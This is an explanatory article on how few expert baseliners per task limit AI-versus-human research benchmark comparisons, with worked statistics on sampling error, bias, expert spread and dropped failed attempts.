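# How few human experts limit what AI-versus-human research comparisons can show

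## What is a human baseline, and why does the number of people behind it matter?

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people perform a task that an AI system also attempts. Without one, the system's score is hard to interpret. If a program scores 0.60 on a new machine-learning problem, a reader learns little until a professional in the field has tried the same problem. Baselines are especially important in the study of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to work through long tasks. When the task is AI research itself, people want to know whether the agent is as good as an expert, and the most direct way to find out is to give both the same work.

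Experts are expensive, and a research task can take one of them a week or more, so studies often use only two or three people per task. Different experts would have produced different scores, and perhaps a different conclusion. Researchers can estimate how much the conclusion depends on who was recruited.

### The parts of a comparison

A comparison starts from a task and a rule for scoring it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight AI research tasks for *TasteVal* and kept them secret so that no model could have seen solutions beforehand. In the one sample task they published, which is not among the eight, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, all raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts fresh text. The researcher designs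 the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, always the same one, writes and runs the code. The budget is 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

Twenty AI models took the test, with six tries, or agent runs, per task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had experience directly related to their task and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A person who attempts a task to provide a human comparison is called a baseliner, and one baseliner's single try at one task is a human attempt. The 24 human attempts covered eight tasks, an average of three per task, and every task had at least two.

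The last step is to reduce the human attempts on a task to one number, the human reference, for comparison with the agents. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt rather than the mean, which would have been easier to beat. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 still came out ahead. Averaged over tasks, the best human attempt took 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score.

Other studies build their human baselines differently. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch, and proposed the test as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Eight people who held a PhD in machine learning, or were working towards one, made three attempts at each of four papers, twelve in all, so some of them must have tried more than one paper. The best attempt at each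 paper set the "expert" score, which averaged 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1. A survey of the field, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), found no later results for this test, so the comparison is no guide to current agents.

Some benchmarks have no baseliners. *ResearchGym* (2026) uses the result reported in the original research paper as a "soft upper bound on human performance". This is also a human reference, but it comes from a single team's finished work.

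### Which experts?

A human baseline is always meant to represent some population, whether or not the study names it. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to decide early whether to compare a system with novices, experts or a mixture. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to define the population by its expertise and familiarity with AI, and to distinguish it from the sample they actually obtained, on the grounds that nobody can generalise from a population as vague as "users" or "workers".

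Who belongs in a human baseline depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about human-level ability in general, but it would not help decide whether an agent can replace a researcher at an AI company.

For *TasteVal*, the population is presumably something like machine-learning researchers who know the problem area, have worked at a strong laboratory or university, and will take on a paid job that took the median baseliner 67 hours. The last condition excludes experts who are too busy or too well paid to accept such a job, so the sample cannot represent them.

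Even after we decide which population the baseline represents, "the agent matches experts" can mean several things. Suppose three experts score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 on a task, where higher is better, for a mean of 0.50. An agent averages 0.60 on the same task.

If "experts" means these three people, the agent beat their average and beat two of them individually. Their scores are fixed, so only luck in the agent's runs could change that result. But nearly all readers of a benchmark want to learn about experts in general, not just these three people in the week they were tested.

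If "experts" means the average expert, 0.50 is an estimate of the mean score that the whole population of experts would get. The difference between the two is the sampling error. It depends on who happened to take part and how they did that day, since even the same three people would probably not get exactly the same scores again.

If "experts" means the best experts, the relevant number is a top expert's result rather than the mean, and 0.70 is only a stand-in for it. That figure is the best result from three people, possibly none of whom are near the top of the field, and the best result tends to rise with the number of attempts.

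The same four numbers can therefore support a yes, a maybe or a probably not. Claims about rank have the same problem. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) tested models on detective puzzles and found that, over nine months of 2025, their performance rose from the lower quartile of the human comparison group to roughly the top 5%. Such a claim depends on the highest human scores, and a small group gives the least information about that part of the range.

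### Sampling error and bias

Sampling error shrinks as more people take part, because high and low scorers increasingly offset one another in the average. Cowley and colleagues, for instance, taught people to recognise computer-generated objects from a few examples. They kept 134 participants after quality checks and collected 50 responses per trial. On the easier trials, with objects from classes that participants had seen five times, average accuracy was 94.6%, with a 95% confidence interval (a margin of uncertainty, explained in the worked example below) of only 94.3% to 94.8%.

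Bias is an error that pushes all the attempts in the same direction, so adding people doesn't reduce it. In the same experiment, Cowley and colleagues wanted to compare learning, not memory. An algorithm can store every pixel of an image, while people forget what they saw a minute ago, so the researchers showed their participants blurred reminders of the earlier objects. Without the reminders, all the human scores would probably have been lower, and testing another thousand participants would only have measured the wrong quantity more precisely.

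The usual sources of bias in research comparisons are unequal time, tools, pay and motivation. The baseliners in *PaperBench* could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. They worked part-time over as long as four weeks, and after the first week only the best performer on each paper continued. The agents ran without a break, most of them for at most 12 hours, though o1 ran for 36 hours in the comparison with people. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the result overall, but using thirty baseliners instead of three would not reduce the bias.

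*TasteVal* matched conditions more closely. People and models had the same budgets and the same coding agent. Baseliners could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Some asymmetry remained. An automatic monitor rejected proposed experiments that were too vague or otherwise broke the rules. It rejected 5.6 proposals per run from the baseliners behind the reference, compared with 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Across all the human runs, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of processor time and the last ten, which looks like people learning an unfamiliar interface. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that rejections used none of the computing budget, and they reasonably do not treat them as clear evidence that the setup held people back. If it did, however, recruiting 72 experts instead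 of 24 would not have fixed the problem.

Similarly, if a researcher puts less effort into work done for an hourly wage, with no credit for the result, than into a project of their own, the same is presumably true of most of the sample.

A confidence interval computed from the scores covers only sampling error, so a study with a narrow interval can still make a badly unfair comparison. Even when the comparison is fair, the interval can be too wide to support a conclusion. Studies with two or three experts per task run this risk however well they are organised.

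### A worked example

Expert spread is the standard deviation (SD) of scores among experts attempting the same task, which is roughly how far a typical expert lands from the average. Recruiting more experts does not make it smaller. The standard error is the SD of the averages we would get from repeating the study many times with new samples. For a simple average, it equals the expert spread divided by the square root of the number of people, so quadrupling that number halves the standard error. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the SD with the standard error among the most common data-entry errors in such reviews. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual approximation is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

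The three invented experts scored 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, which gives a mean of 0.50 and an SD of 0.20. In the same example, the agent averages 0.60 over 10 runs, with an SD of 0.15, so it leads the experts' mean by 0.10.

If we count only the agent's noise, the standard error of that lead is 0.15/√10, or about 0.047. Two standard errors either side of 0.10 gives an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. This interval excludes zero, so a paper could report that the agent significantly outperforms experts.

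The human average has a standard error of its own, 0.20/√3, or about 0.115. Because the two errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.047² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.125

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate standard errors for the difference between two AI models, and the same arithmetic applies when one side is a group of people. The interval now runs from about −0.15 to 0.35, so the agent may be far ahead of the average expert or clearly behind, and an interval this wide is not evidence that the two are equal.

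The table adds two variations, keeping the averages and SDs as they were.

| What the calculation counts | Standard error of the lead | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent noise only (10 runs) | 0.047 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 10 agent runs and 3 experts | 0.125 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| 1,000 agent runs and 3 experts | 0.116 | −0.13 to 0.33 |
| 10 agent runs and 12 experts | 0.075 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

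A hundredfold increase in agent runs barely narrows the interval, because the three experts account for about 86% of the squared error. Adding nine experts narrows it much more, though in this example the interval still includes zero. A cruder check also shows how much the result depends on each expert. Replacing the one who scored 0.30 with one who scores 0.70 raises the human average to 0.63, which puts the agent behind.

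The interval in the first row is valid for judging whether the agent beats the average of these three attempts, but not for drawing conclusions about experts in general.

Published comparisons use intervals of that narrow kind. *PaperBench* plots agent scores with error bars from three repeated runs, but human scores without error bars. *TasteVal* gives a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for Opus 5.5's ratio of 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data with replacement. They resampled the tasks and the agent runs but held the human reference fixed, although they also remark on "a large variance in human performance". Their interval therefore doesn't account for how the ratio might change with a different set of experts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as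 an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of a population quantity, and the same is true of a human reference.

The wider interval in the example is still too narrow. Going two standard errors either way is reasonable when the SD is well known, but here the SD is estimated from three scores. Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments*, simulated 10,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from a population whose SD they had set. Smaller samples tended to understate the spread, and their estimates of it varied more from one dataset to the next. Three experts who happen to agree will make the human reference look far more certain than it is, which is why intervals designed for small samples use a multiplier larger than two. With a single expert, the spread can't be estimated. Cowley and colleagues describe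 a claim, based on a comparison with one annotator, that an image classifier had exceeded human performance.

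## How many people stand behind published comparisons with expert researchers?

Some researchers who compare AI systems with experts report how many people took part, while others report the number of attempts or of answers to individual questions. A large total can mislead because it may be spread thinly over many tasks or come from only a few people.

The table lists six comparisons from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers recruited people to supply the human figure. Two of them, *PaperBench* and *TasteVal*, appeared in the previous section. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, rates an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the agent completes half the time. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models and people build AI agents for simulated business clients. The other two use short questions instead of long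 tasks. In *Sci∏vot* (SciPivot in plain type), Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested judgement about what a research project should do next. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to predict experimental results.

| Comparison | Tasks with a human side | People and attempts | Human reference | Does an error bar cover the human side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, *PaperBench* | 4 papers | 8 people, 3 attempts per paper | Best attempt | No, only repeated agent runs |
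| METR, time-horizon suite (2025 version) | About 170, some with only an estimated time | Roughly 800 attempts, about 5 per task on average, including failures | Geometric mean time of the successful attempts | No, only tasks and agent runs |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, *TasteVal* | 8 | 24 people, at least 2 per task | Best attempt | No, only tasks and agent runs |
| Srivastava and colleagues, *AppSci-Bench* | 7 | 2 people per task, one attempt each | Both scores and their mean | No, only repeated agent builds |
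| Sun and colleagues, *SciPivot* | 248 cases | 13 people, apparently 1 answer per case | Share correct (73.4%) | No, only the models' answers |
| Sehwag and colleagues, *SciPredict* | 405 questions | Probably 39 people (inferred below), apparently 1 answer per question in each of two rounds | Share correct (20.25%, or 20.99% with background facts) | No, only repeated model trials |

Whether three attempts per task is too few depends on the claim. The mean of the three invented experts in the previous section had a standard error of about 0.115. If eight tasks each had three experts with the same spread, the average over all eight would have a standard error of about 0.04, because an unusually strong group on one task tends to offset a weak group on another. A claim about the average over these eight tasks therefore needs fewer people per task than a claim about one of them.

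Averaging over tasks offsets individual experts' errors well only if different people attempt different tasks. Someone who attempts more than one, as happened in *PaperBench*, brings the same strengths to each, so the errors offset each other less well. Averaging also works best when the human reference is a mean. A best-of-three reference tends to fall short of the best of a larger group on every task, so averaging over tasks does not remove the shortfall.

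### Many answers from each person

A research task that takes a week produces one score per person. A question about research judgement takes far less time, so one person can answer dozens. This makes it much easier to collect many human answers, but they can come from only a few people, so the number of answers is a poor measure of how much we know about experts.

Sun and colleagues drew their questions from 26 real projects in six scientific fields. Over about six months, senior researchers supervised AI agents on these projects and stepped in when an agent's plan looked mistaken. Each of the 248 cases pairs the agent's original plan with a plan reconstructed from the senior researcher's correction and what followed. The person or model under test reads the project's files as they stood before the correction, then picks one of the two plans. Choosing the corrected plan counts as right,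 so guessing would be right half the time.

In one case, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems. The agent proposed repeating the test with a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model, and an audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's output. When the researchers regraded the same output properly, 70 of the 480 answers were correct. The corrected plan in the benchmark was to fix the grading and keep the small model.

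The human participants were thirteen PhD students and postdocs who had no previous contact with the projects. They chose the corrected plan in 182 of the 248 cases, or 73.4%. The best model that read the project files, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at one of its higher effort settings, scored 63.5%. Sun and colleagues kept 29,760 model runs, or 120 per case, but apparently only one human answer per case.

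The simplest way to estimate the precision of the 73.4% figure is to treat the 248 answers as independent. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.8 percentage points here and gives a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 79%. This calculation would be right if 248 different people had each judged one case.

Thirteen people judged the cases, about 19 each if they shared the work evenly. Some people are presumably better judges than others, and recruiting a strong one makes about 19 answers more likely to be right. Those answers are therefore not 19 independent pieces of evidence about researchers in general.

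Suppose that the true accuracies of such researchers vary with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure, but not an extravagant one). The luck of recruitment then contributes a standard error of 10/√13, or 2.8 points, on top of the luck of individual answers. Written out, with accuracies as fractions:

standard error² ≈ (variance between people ÷ number of people) + (remaining variance ÷ number of answers)

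≈ 0.010/13 + 0.185/248 ≈ 0.0015

The standard error is now 3.9 points instead of 2.8, and the interval runs from about 66% to 81%. More cases would shrink only the second term. Even if the same thirteen people had judged ten thousand cases, the standard error would still be about 2.8 points, because we would have learned little more about anyone else.

Dividing the work unevenly makes the human figure depend more on who happened to be recruited. If one person had judged 100 of the cases and the other twelve had shared the remaining 148, the figure would depend on recruitment about as much as one from five people with equal shares. Thirteen is therefore the most people the result can effectively represent, and a report should also give the number of cases each person judged.

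Sun and colleagues addressed the same problem for the tasks. Cases from one project resemble each other, and the projects contributed between one and 43 cases each. They therefore calculated the models' intervals twice, once by resampling single cases and once by resampling whole projects. Astra's interval at medium effort widened from 53.8–65.1% to 52.6–67.0%. The human figure of 73.4% has neither kind of interval, but a similar calculation would work for the people by resampling the thirteen researchers and keeping each one's answers together.

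Collecting many answers from each person does help researchers see how much people differ. One score from one week of work mixes skill with luck. With 19 cases each, luck alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the thirteen people's scores had a standard deviation close to that, there would be little sign of real differences in skill. If the standard deviation were 14 points, a reasonable estimate is that real differences in skill have a standard deviation of about 10 points. This check requires each person's score, not just the total.

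The advantage disappears quickly when the results are split up, as Sun and colleagues do when they plot human accuracy by scientific field and by type of judgement. Earth sciences has five cases. The category for needlessly repeating an experiment has four, so one different answer would change human accuracy there by 25 percentage points.

The thirteen participants had an AI assistant to explain the files and the differences between the plans. Its default model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored only 29.2% at medium effort when it read the project files and chose a plan itself. An assistant that tends to favour the wrong plan could mislead all the participants in the same way, and adding more people would not remove that error. The assistant could also have helped them navigate an unfamiliar project. The 73.4% result is for junior researchers with an assistant, so it does not show how well senior researchers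 would do, or how well these participants would do alone.

Each case began with a plan that a human had corrected, and Sun and colleagues then kept almost only cases where the models' answers varied. They say that the scores do not measure accuracy on research decisions in general, and this applies to the human score too.

### A cohort described in percentages

Sehwag and colleagues took 405 questions from experimental physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its result. About 40% are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a number or a short written answer. The fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored about 20%.

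Writing and checking the questions took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000. The experts who wrote the questions were a different group from the baseliners, so this effort is not evidence of a large human baseline. The number of question writers doesn't affect how precisely the study measured human accuracy.

Sehwag and colleagues describe the baseliners in percentages: 74.4% held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees; 48.7% were biologists, 33.3% chemists and 17.9% physicists; and 5.1% came from Colombia. The smallest group that fits all these percentages is 39 people, including 29 with doctorates, 19 biologists and two people from Colombia. Any multiple of 39 would fit equally well, so the headcount is still an inference, and readers shouldn't have to work it out this way.

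The accuracy figures also suggest that each question got one human answer per round. Without background facts, the experts scored 20.25%, which is 82 correct answers out of 405. With the facts, they scored 20.99%, or 85 out of 405. The results for each field are also consistent with one answer per question. The same people answered the same questions in both rounds, so the second round added information about the effect of background facts but no new experts.

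If there were 39 people, each answered about ten questions per round. That tells us more about experts than thirteen people answering nineteen questions each. Treating the 405 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.0 points, and allowing for the same hypothetical 10-point differences between people raises it only to about 2.5. With this many people, chance in who was recruited adds less error than chance in individual answers.

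The figures for separate fields are much weaker evidence. Experts answered 9 of 102 chemistry questions correctly (8.8%), compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics. If there were 39 experts in total, 13 were chemists. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that chemistry tends to be the most challenging field, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro did no worse in chemistry (26.1%) than in biology (24.5%). The chemistry questions may have been particularly hard for people, or the chemists may have been less suited to their questions than the biologists and physicists were to theirs. With only one expert answer per question, we can't tell a hard question from a poorly matched expert.

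The experts may not all have been well matched to their questions. Sehwag and colleagues say they assigned questions to people with relevant expertise, but their published list of who covered what includes zoology among the backgrounds for high-energy physics and for quantum physics. This may be a quirk of how people described their degrees, but a group made up mostly of PhDs does not necessarily include experts in each of the 33 subfields.

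The study's most striking result about the experts is that their accuracy rose with how feasible they thought it was to answer a question without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer this way, and about 80% of the time on those they judged very feasible. The models showed no comparable pattern. But the experts gave only 82 to 85 correct answers in total, so the group with 80% accuracy cannot contain many more than 100 questions, and probably contains far fewer. If a handful of people supplied most of the "very feasible" ratings, the 80% figure mostly reflects their accuracy. The gap is so large that the general pattern may well hold for other experts, but the exact figures could change considerably.

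### Two comparisons from Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of human researchers with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The study examined ten failures, and 28 human researchers worked on seven of them. If each person took one failure, an average of four people worked on each of the seven.

Four experts are slightly more than the two or three in *AppSci-Bench* and *TasteVal*, but still few. With a multiplier suited to samples of four, the 95% interval extends about 1.6 expert spreads either side of the mean. An agent would have to finish well above a typical expert to show, from one failure alone, that it had beaten the population average. Pooling the seven failures helps, for the reason given earlier. It does not help with the other three, and a comparison with people should leave them out of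 the agents' average.

Anthropic's training-code task has a different kind of human reference. The model receives code for training a small language model and has to make it run faster. Anthropic's yardstick is that a skilled human would need 4 to 8 hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people this figure is based on. It could be a range observed among ten engineers or one experienced person's estimate. These would deserve very different amounts of trust, because an observed range would give some indication of how much experts vary, while an estimated range would reflect how unsure the estimator was.

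The yardstick also gives a human time only for a fourfold speed-up. If an agent makes the code ten times faster, we can't convert that result into human hours by simple proportion, because the easy improvements usually come first. A person might need days for the rest, or might never reach a tenfold speed-up.

### Kaggle leaderboards

Researchers can compare AI with a large human sample without recruiting anyone. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) built *MLE-bench* from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models for a given dataset. They placed AI agents' entries on each competition's public ranking of human entrants. Agents earn bronze, silver or gold medals under roughly the same rules as humans. In a competition with at least a thousand teams, for instance, the top 10% receive a bronze or better.

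With this many entrants, sampling error is very small. If we treat a thousand teams as a random sample from a larger population of possible entrants, the score that marks off the top 10% of the sample has a standard error of only about one percentile point in the population. Three recruited experts are too few to locate the top 10% at all. Srivastava and colleagues compare their own human baseline, which has two participants per task, to the one in *MLE-bench*, which uses a full leaderboard. Both grade agents against human results, but they are very different samples of people.

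The drawback is that anyone can enter a Kaggle competition, so a leaderboard mixes professionals with students and people who submitted one entry and lost interest. Each entry belongs to a team, which may have one member or several. Some teams work for months, and the human scores date from the time of the competition, when entrants had older tools. Nobody can predict whether these factors together favor the AI or the humans. Beating the median entrant may be much easier than beating a median research engineer, but beating the winners may be harder because they often specialize in such contests.

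A Kaggle competition gives every entrant a fixed dataset and a clear measure of success. A high rank is therefore good evidence of skill at that kind of engineering, but weaker evidence of skill at research in which choosing the question and the measure is part of the job. A leaderboard can show very precisely how an AI compares with Kaggle entrants, but a claim about expert researchers also needs an argument that they resemble those entrants in the relevant way.

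### The pattern in the table

All six comparisons in the table report some measure of variation or uncertainty for the AI systems, but none reports an error bar showing how much the human results might change if different people had taken part. *AppSci-Bench* comes closest because it prints both human scores for each task, so readers can see how far apart they are. The four comparisons with long tasks average between two and about five human attempts per task. The two with short questions have hundreds of human answers, but apparently only one per question in any round.

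These six comparisons cover only part of the field, and some others used more experts. *RE-Bench*, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that METR published in late 2024, drew on 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, or about ten attempts per task. A conclusion reported without error bars can also still be correct. Two or three experts are enough if experts nearly always get similar scores on the same task, but even ten may be too few if their scores vary widely.

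## How much do experts differ on the same task?

Benchmark papers rarely state the expert spread, but readers can calculate it when a paper prints individual results.

Scores and completion times need different measures of spread. A score usually runs from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.10 is easy to interpret. Times are better compared as ratios, because someone who works at half the usual speed takes ten extra minutes on a ten-minute job and ten extra hours on a ten-hour one. The spread of times is therefore easier to handle as the standard deviation of their logarithms.

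### Scores from pairs of attempts

The pairs of human scores that Srivastava and colleagues published for *AppSci-Bench* allow a rough estimate of how much experts differ on the same task. Participants had about four hours to interview the simulated client and build an agent, which was then run on the same hidden tests as the models' agents.

| Task | Lower score | Higher score | Difference | Difference squared |
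|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.0841 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.0529 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.0441 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.0361 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.0144 |

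One pair gives a very poor estimate of the spread. The two people who checked invoices got the same score, which would imply that experts never differ on that task. Pooling the pairs gives something more useful. Each score in a pair lies half the difference *d* away from the pair's mean, so the variance estimated from that pair is *d*²/2. Averaging this over the tasks and taking the square root gives

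expert spread = √(sum of squared differences ÷ (2 × number of tasks)) = √(0.246 ÷ 14) ≈ 0.13

The appendix gives the lower call-summary score as 0.46 instead of 0.45, which doesn't change the rounded result.

With a standard deviation (SD) of 0.13, two randomly chosen participants would differ by about 0.15 on average, and the mean of two would have a standard error of about 0.09. The three invented experts in the first section had a larger SD, 0.20. That is still plausible, because seven pairs only narrow the true SD to between about 0.09 and 0.27, even if the scores follow a normal distribution.

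The calculation also assumes that people differ equally on every task, which is probably false. On one task, two people scored 0.99, which left no room for a better expert to stand out. Without that task, the estimate rises to 0.14. The bank task may have the opposite problem, since both people scored near the bottom of the scale.

Some of the differences seem to come from how well people questioned the client. On the call-summary task, one participant uncovered 60% of the hidden requirements and the other 33%, and the first scored much higher. The same pattern appeared on the bank task, where one participant uncovered 92% and the other 46%. But both people who reviewed documents uncovered every requirement, and their scores still differed by 0.23. The two slide-makers each uncovered 88%, and their scores differed by 0.21.

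Participants could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, with Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. Using the same assistant could make people's work more alike, or it could widen the gap between those who direct it well and those who don't. The spread of 0.13 is therefore for people with access to that assistant and may not hold for people working without one.

Srivastava and colleagues don't say which participant made each attempt. If the same two people had done all seven tasks, the table would contain seven comparisons of one pair, and we would know much less about experts in general. The paper's references to "several participants" suggest that there were more than two, but not how many.

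### How much do completion times vary?

Researchers have measured differences in programmers' working times since the 1960s. Sackman, Erikson and Grant's 1968 paper, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, describes an experiment with twelve programmers who averaged seven years' experience. Each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. They debugged one program at an interactive terminal and the other by submitting jobs and waiting two hours for the results.

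The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. This 28-to-1 ratio became a famous measure of how much programmers differ.

*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) explains that the 28:1 ratio is a bad measure because it mixes people who worked under different conditions. Within a single condition, the largest ratio for debugging was about 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers also wrote in assembly, a low-level language, instead of the recommended one, and two of those three took longest. Without the assembly programmers, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

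The ratio of the slowest time to the fastest also grows with the number of people tested, even when the population stays the same. Suppose the natural logarithms of experts' times have an SD of 0.5, so a typical expert's time is within a factor of about 1.6 of the median. With three experts, the slowest will typically take about 2.3 times as long as the fastest. With twelve, the ratio is about 5, and with a hundred it is about 12.

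Prechelt proposed splitting people into a slower and a faster half and dividing the slower half's median time by the faster half's. This ratio is the 75th percentile of the times divided by the 25th, and it doesn't grow with the size of the group. He collected 1,491 timings of 614 people on 61 tasks, including Sackman's data. The ratio was typically about 2, and the SD of the times was typically about half their mean. Sackman and colleagues had found much more variation. The six people who debugged the algebra program at a terminal averaged 34.5 hours, with an SD of 30.5.

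If times follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a normal one), the 75th and 25th percentiles are 1.35 SDs apart on the log scale. If the 75th percentile is twice the 25th, the log SD is therefore ln(2)/1.35, or about 0.5.

People seem to differ more when programming from scratch, where Prechelt found more variation than in tasks such as understanding or modifying existing code. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives figures from a later Prechelt study in which people solved the same problem in seven programming languages. Among those who used Java, the longest time was 17 times the shortest (63 hours against 3.8), but the 75th percentile was only 2.55 times the 25th, which corresponds to a log SD of about 0.7.

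Applying these figures directly to AI researchers would be risky. Most of Prechelt's data came from computer science students, and many participants saved time by handing in worse work, so their times are not fully comparable. But he cites a field study of 166 professional developers that found a ratio of 1.9, very close to his own. He also found no sign that longer tasks produced larger relative differences, although few of his tasks took more than about a day. A log SD of 0.5 to 0.7 seems a reasonable starting assumption for well-defined technical work. I see no reason to expect less variation in open-ended research, and there could easily be more, because one person may find a shortcut that another never considers.

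### METR's baseliners

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR obtained the human completion times behind its time horizons. The task suite contains 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, the seven *RE-Bench* tasks, and 66 very short questions. METR employees answered the short questions, with three or four attempts at each.

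For the longer tasks, METR used contractors with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The paper doesn't give an hourly rate.

The counts of attempts are not entirely consistent. The main text reports 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. An appendix gives the same 286 successes for HCAST alone, out of approximately 460 attempts (62%). The RE-Bench attempts may explain much of the gap. People on those tasks had eight hours to get the highest score they could, with no target score, so success and failure don't apply in the same way. On either count, more than a third of the attempts contributed no completion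 time.

METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead. If all 286 successful baselines were for HCAST tasks, the other 76 tasks have just under four each on average. Some must have only one, because Kwa and colleagues ran some of their checks only on tasks with at least two.

Estimated times can be far from measured ones. In a separate check, METR's baseliners attempted four bug fixes that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two other fixes, estimated at one to four hours, each took between two and three hours. The annotators had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, which probably explains part of the error on the short fixes. METR based its estimates for the 21 HCAST tasks on better evidence, including how long informal trial runs and similar tasks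 took.

METR summarises the successful times on a task by their geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the ordinary mean is 3.7. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times were roughly lognormal and because it predicted the models' performance better than the ordinary mean.

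They also say their times for individual tasks are likely to be noisy, because few people attempted each one. To test how this noise affected their forecasts of future time horizons, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the observed variation in baseline times. The paper doesn't report the SD of that variation. If the SD were 0.5 on the log scale, as in Prechelt's data, the geometric mean of four successful times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3.

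Not all of this variation reflects ability at the task. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On short tasks, differences between experts may partly reflect how quickly they read.

### The effect of dropping failed attempts

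Leaving out failed attempts makes both the average time and the spread between people look smaller than they are. The people who would have needed the longest are the most likely to run out of time or give up, so the successful times come disproportionately from faster people.

Suppose that experts' times on a task are lognormal with a log SD of 0.5, and that everyone stops after eight hours. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, although a strict limit is a simplification. The table shows how large the effect would be if a researcher collected a great many attempts and kept only the successes.

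| True median time | Share who finish | Geometric mean of successful times | Apparent log SD (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 92% | 3.7 hours | 0.43 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 5.4 hours | 0.30 |
| 12 hours | 21% | 6.0 hours | 0.24 |

The four-hour task is hardly affected, but the 12-hour task appears to take half as long as it really does and looks only slightly longer than the eight-hour task. The apparent spread also falls by half, so a standard error calculated from the successful times would be about half what the true spread implies. The tasks with the most misleading averages would therefore also have the standard errors that understate the uncertainty most. Adding baseliners would not help if researchers kept discarding the failures.

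The bias depends on why people fail. If someone stops because they were interrupted, we learn little about how long the task takes, and leaving out such attempts shrinks the sample without distorting it. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of METR's failures had similar causes, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also gave baseliners a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task, since they could earn more by moving on to another. AI agents have no such incentive. These are fair reasons not to treat every human failure as evidence that a task is hard.

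It doesn't remove the bias, though, because people are more likely to get bored or look for better-paid work when a task is going slowly. Kwa and colleagues accept that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. They consider the problem worst for the longer tasks, where baseliners often succeeded less than half the time. If these tasks take people longer than their ratings, METR's time horizons understate what the models can do.

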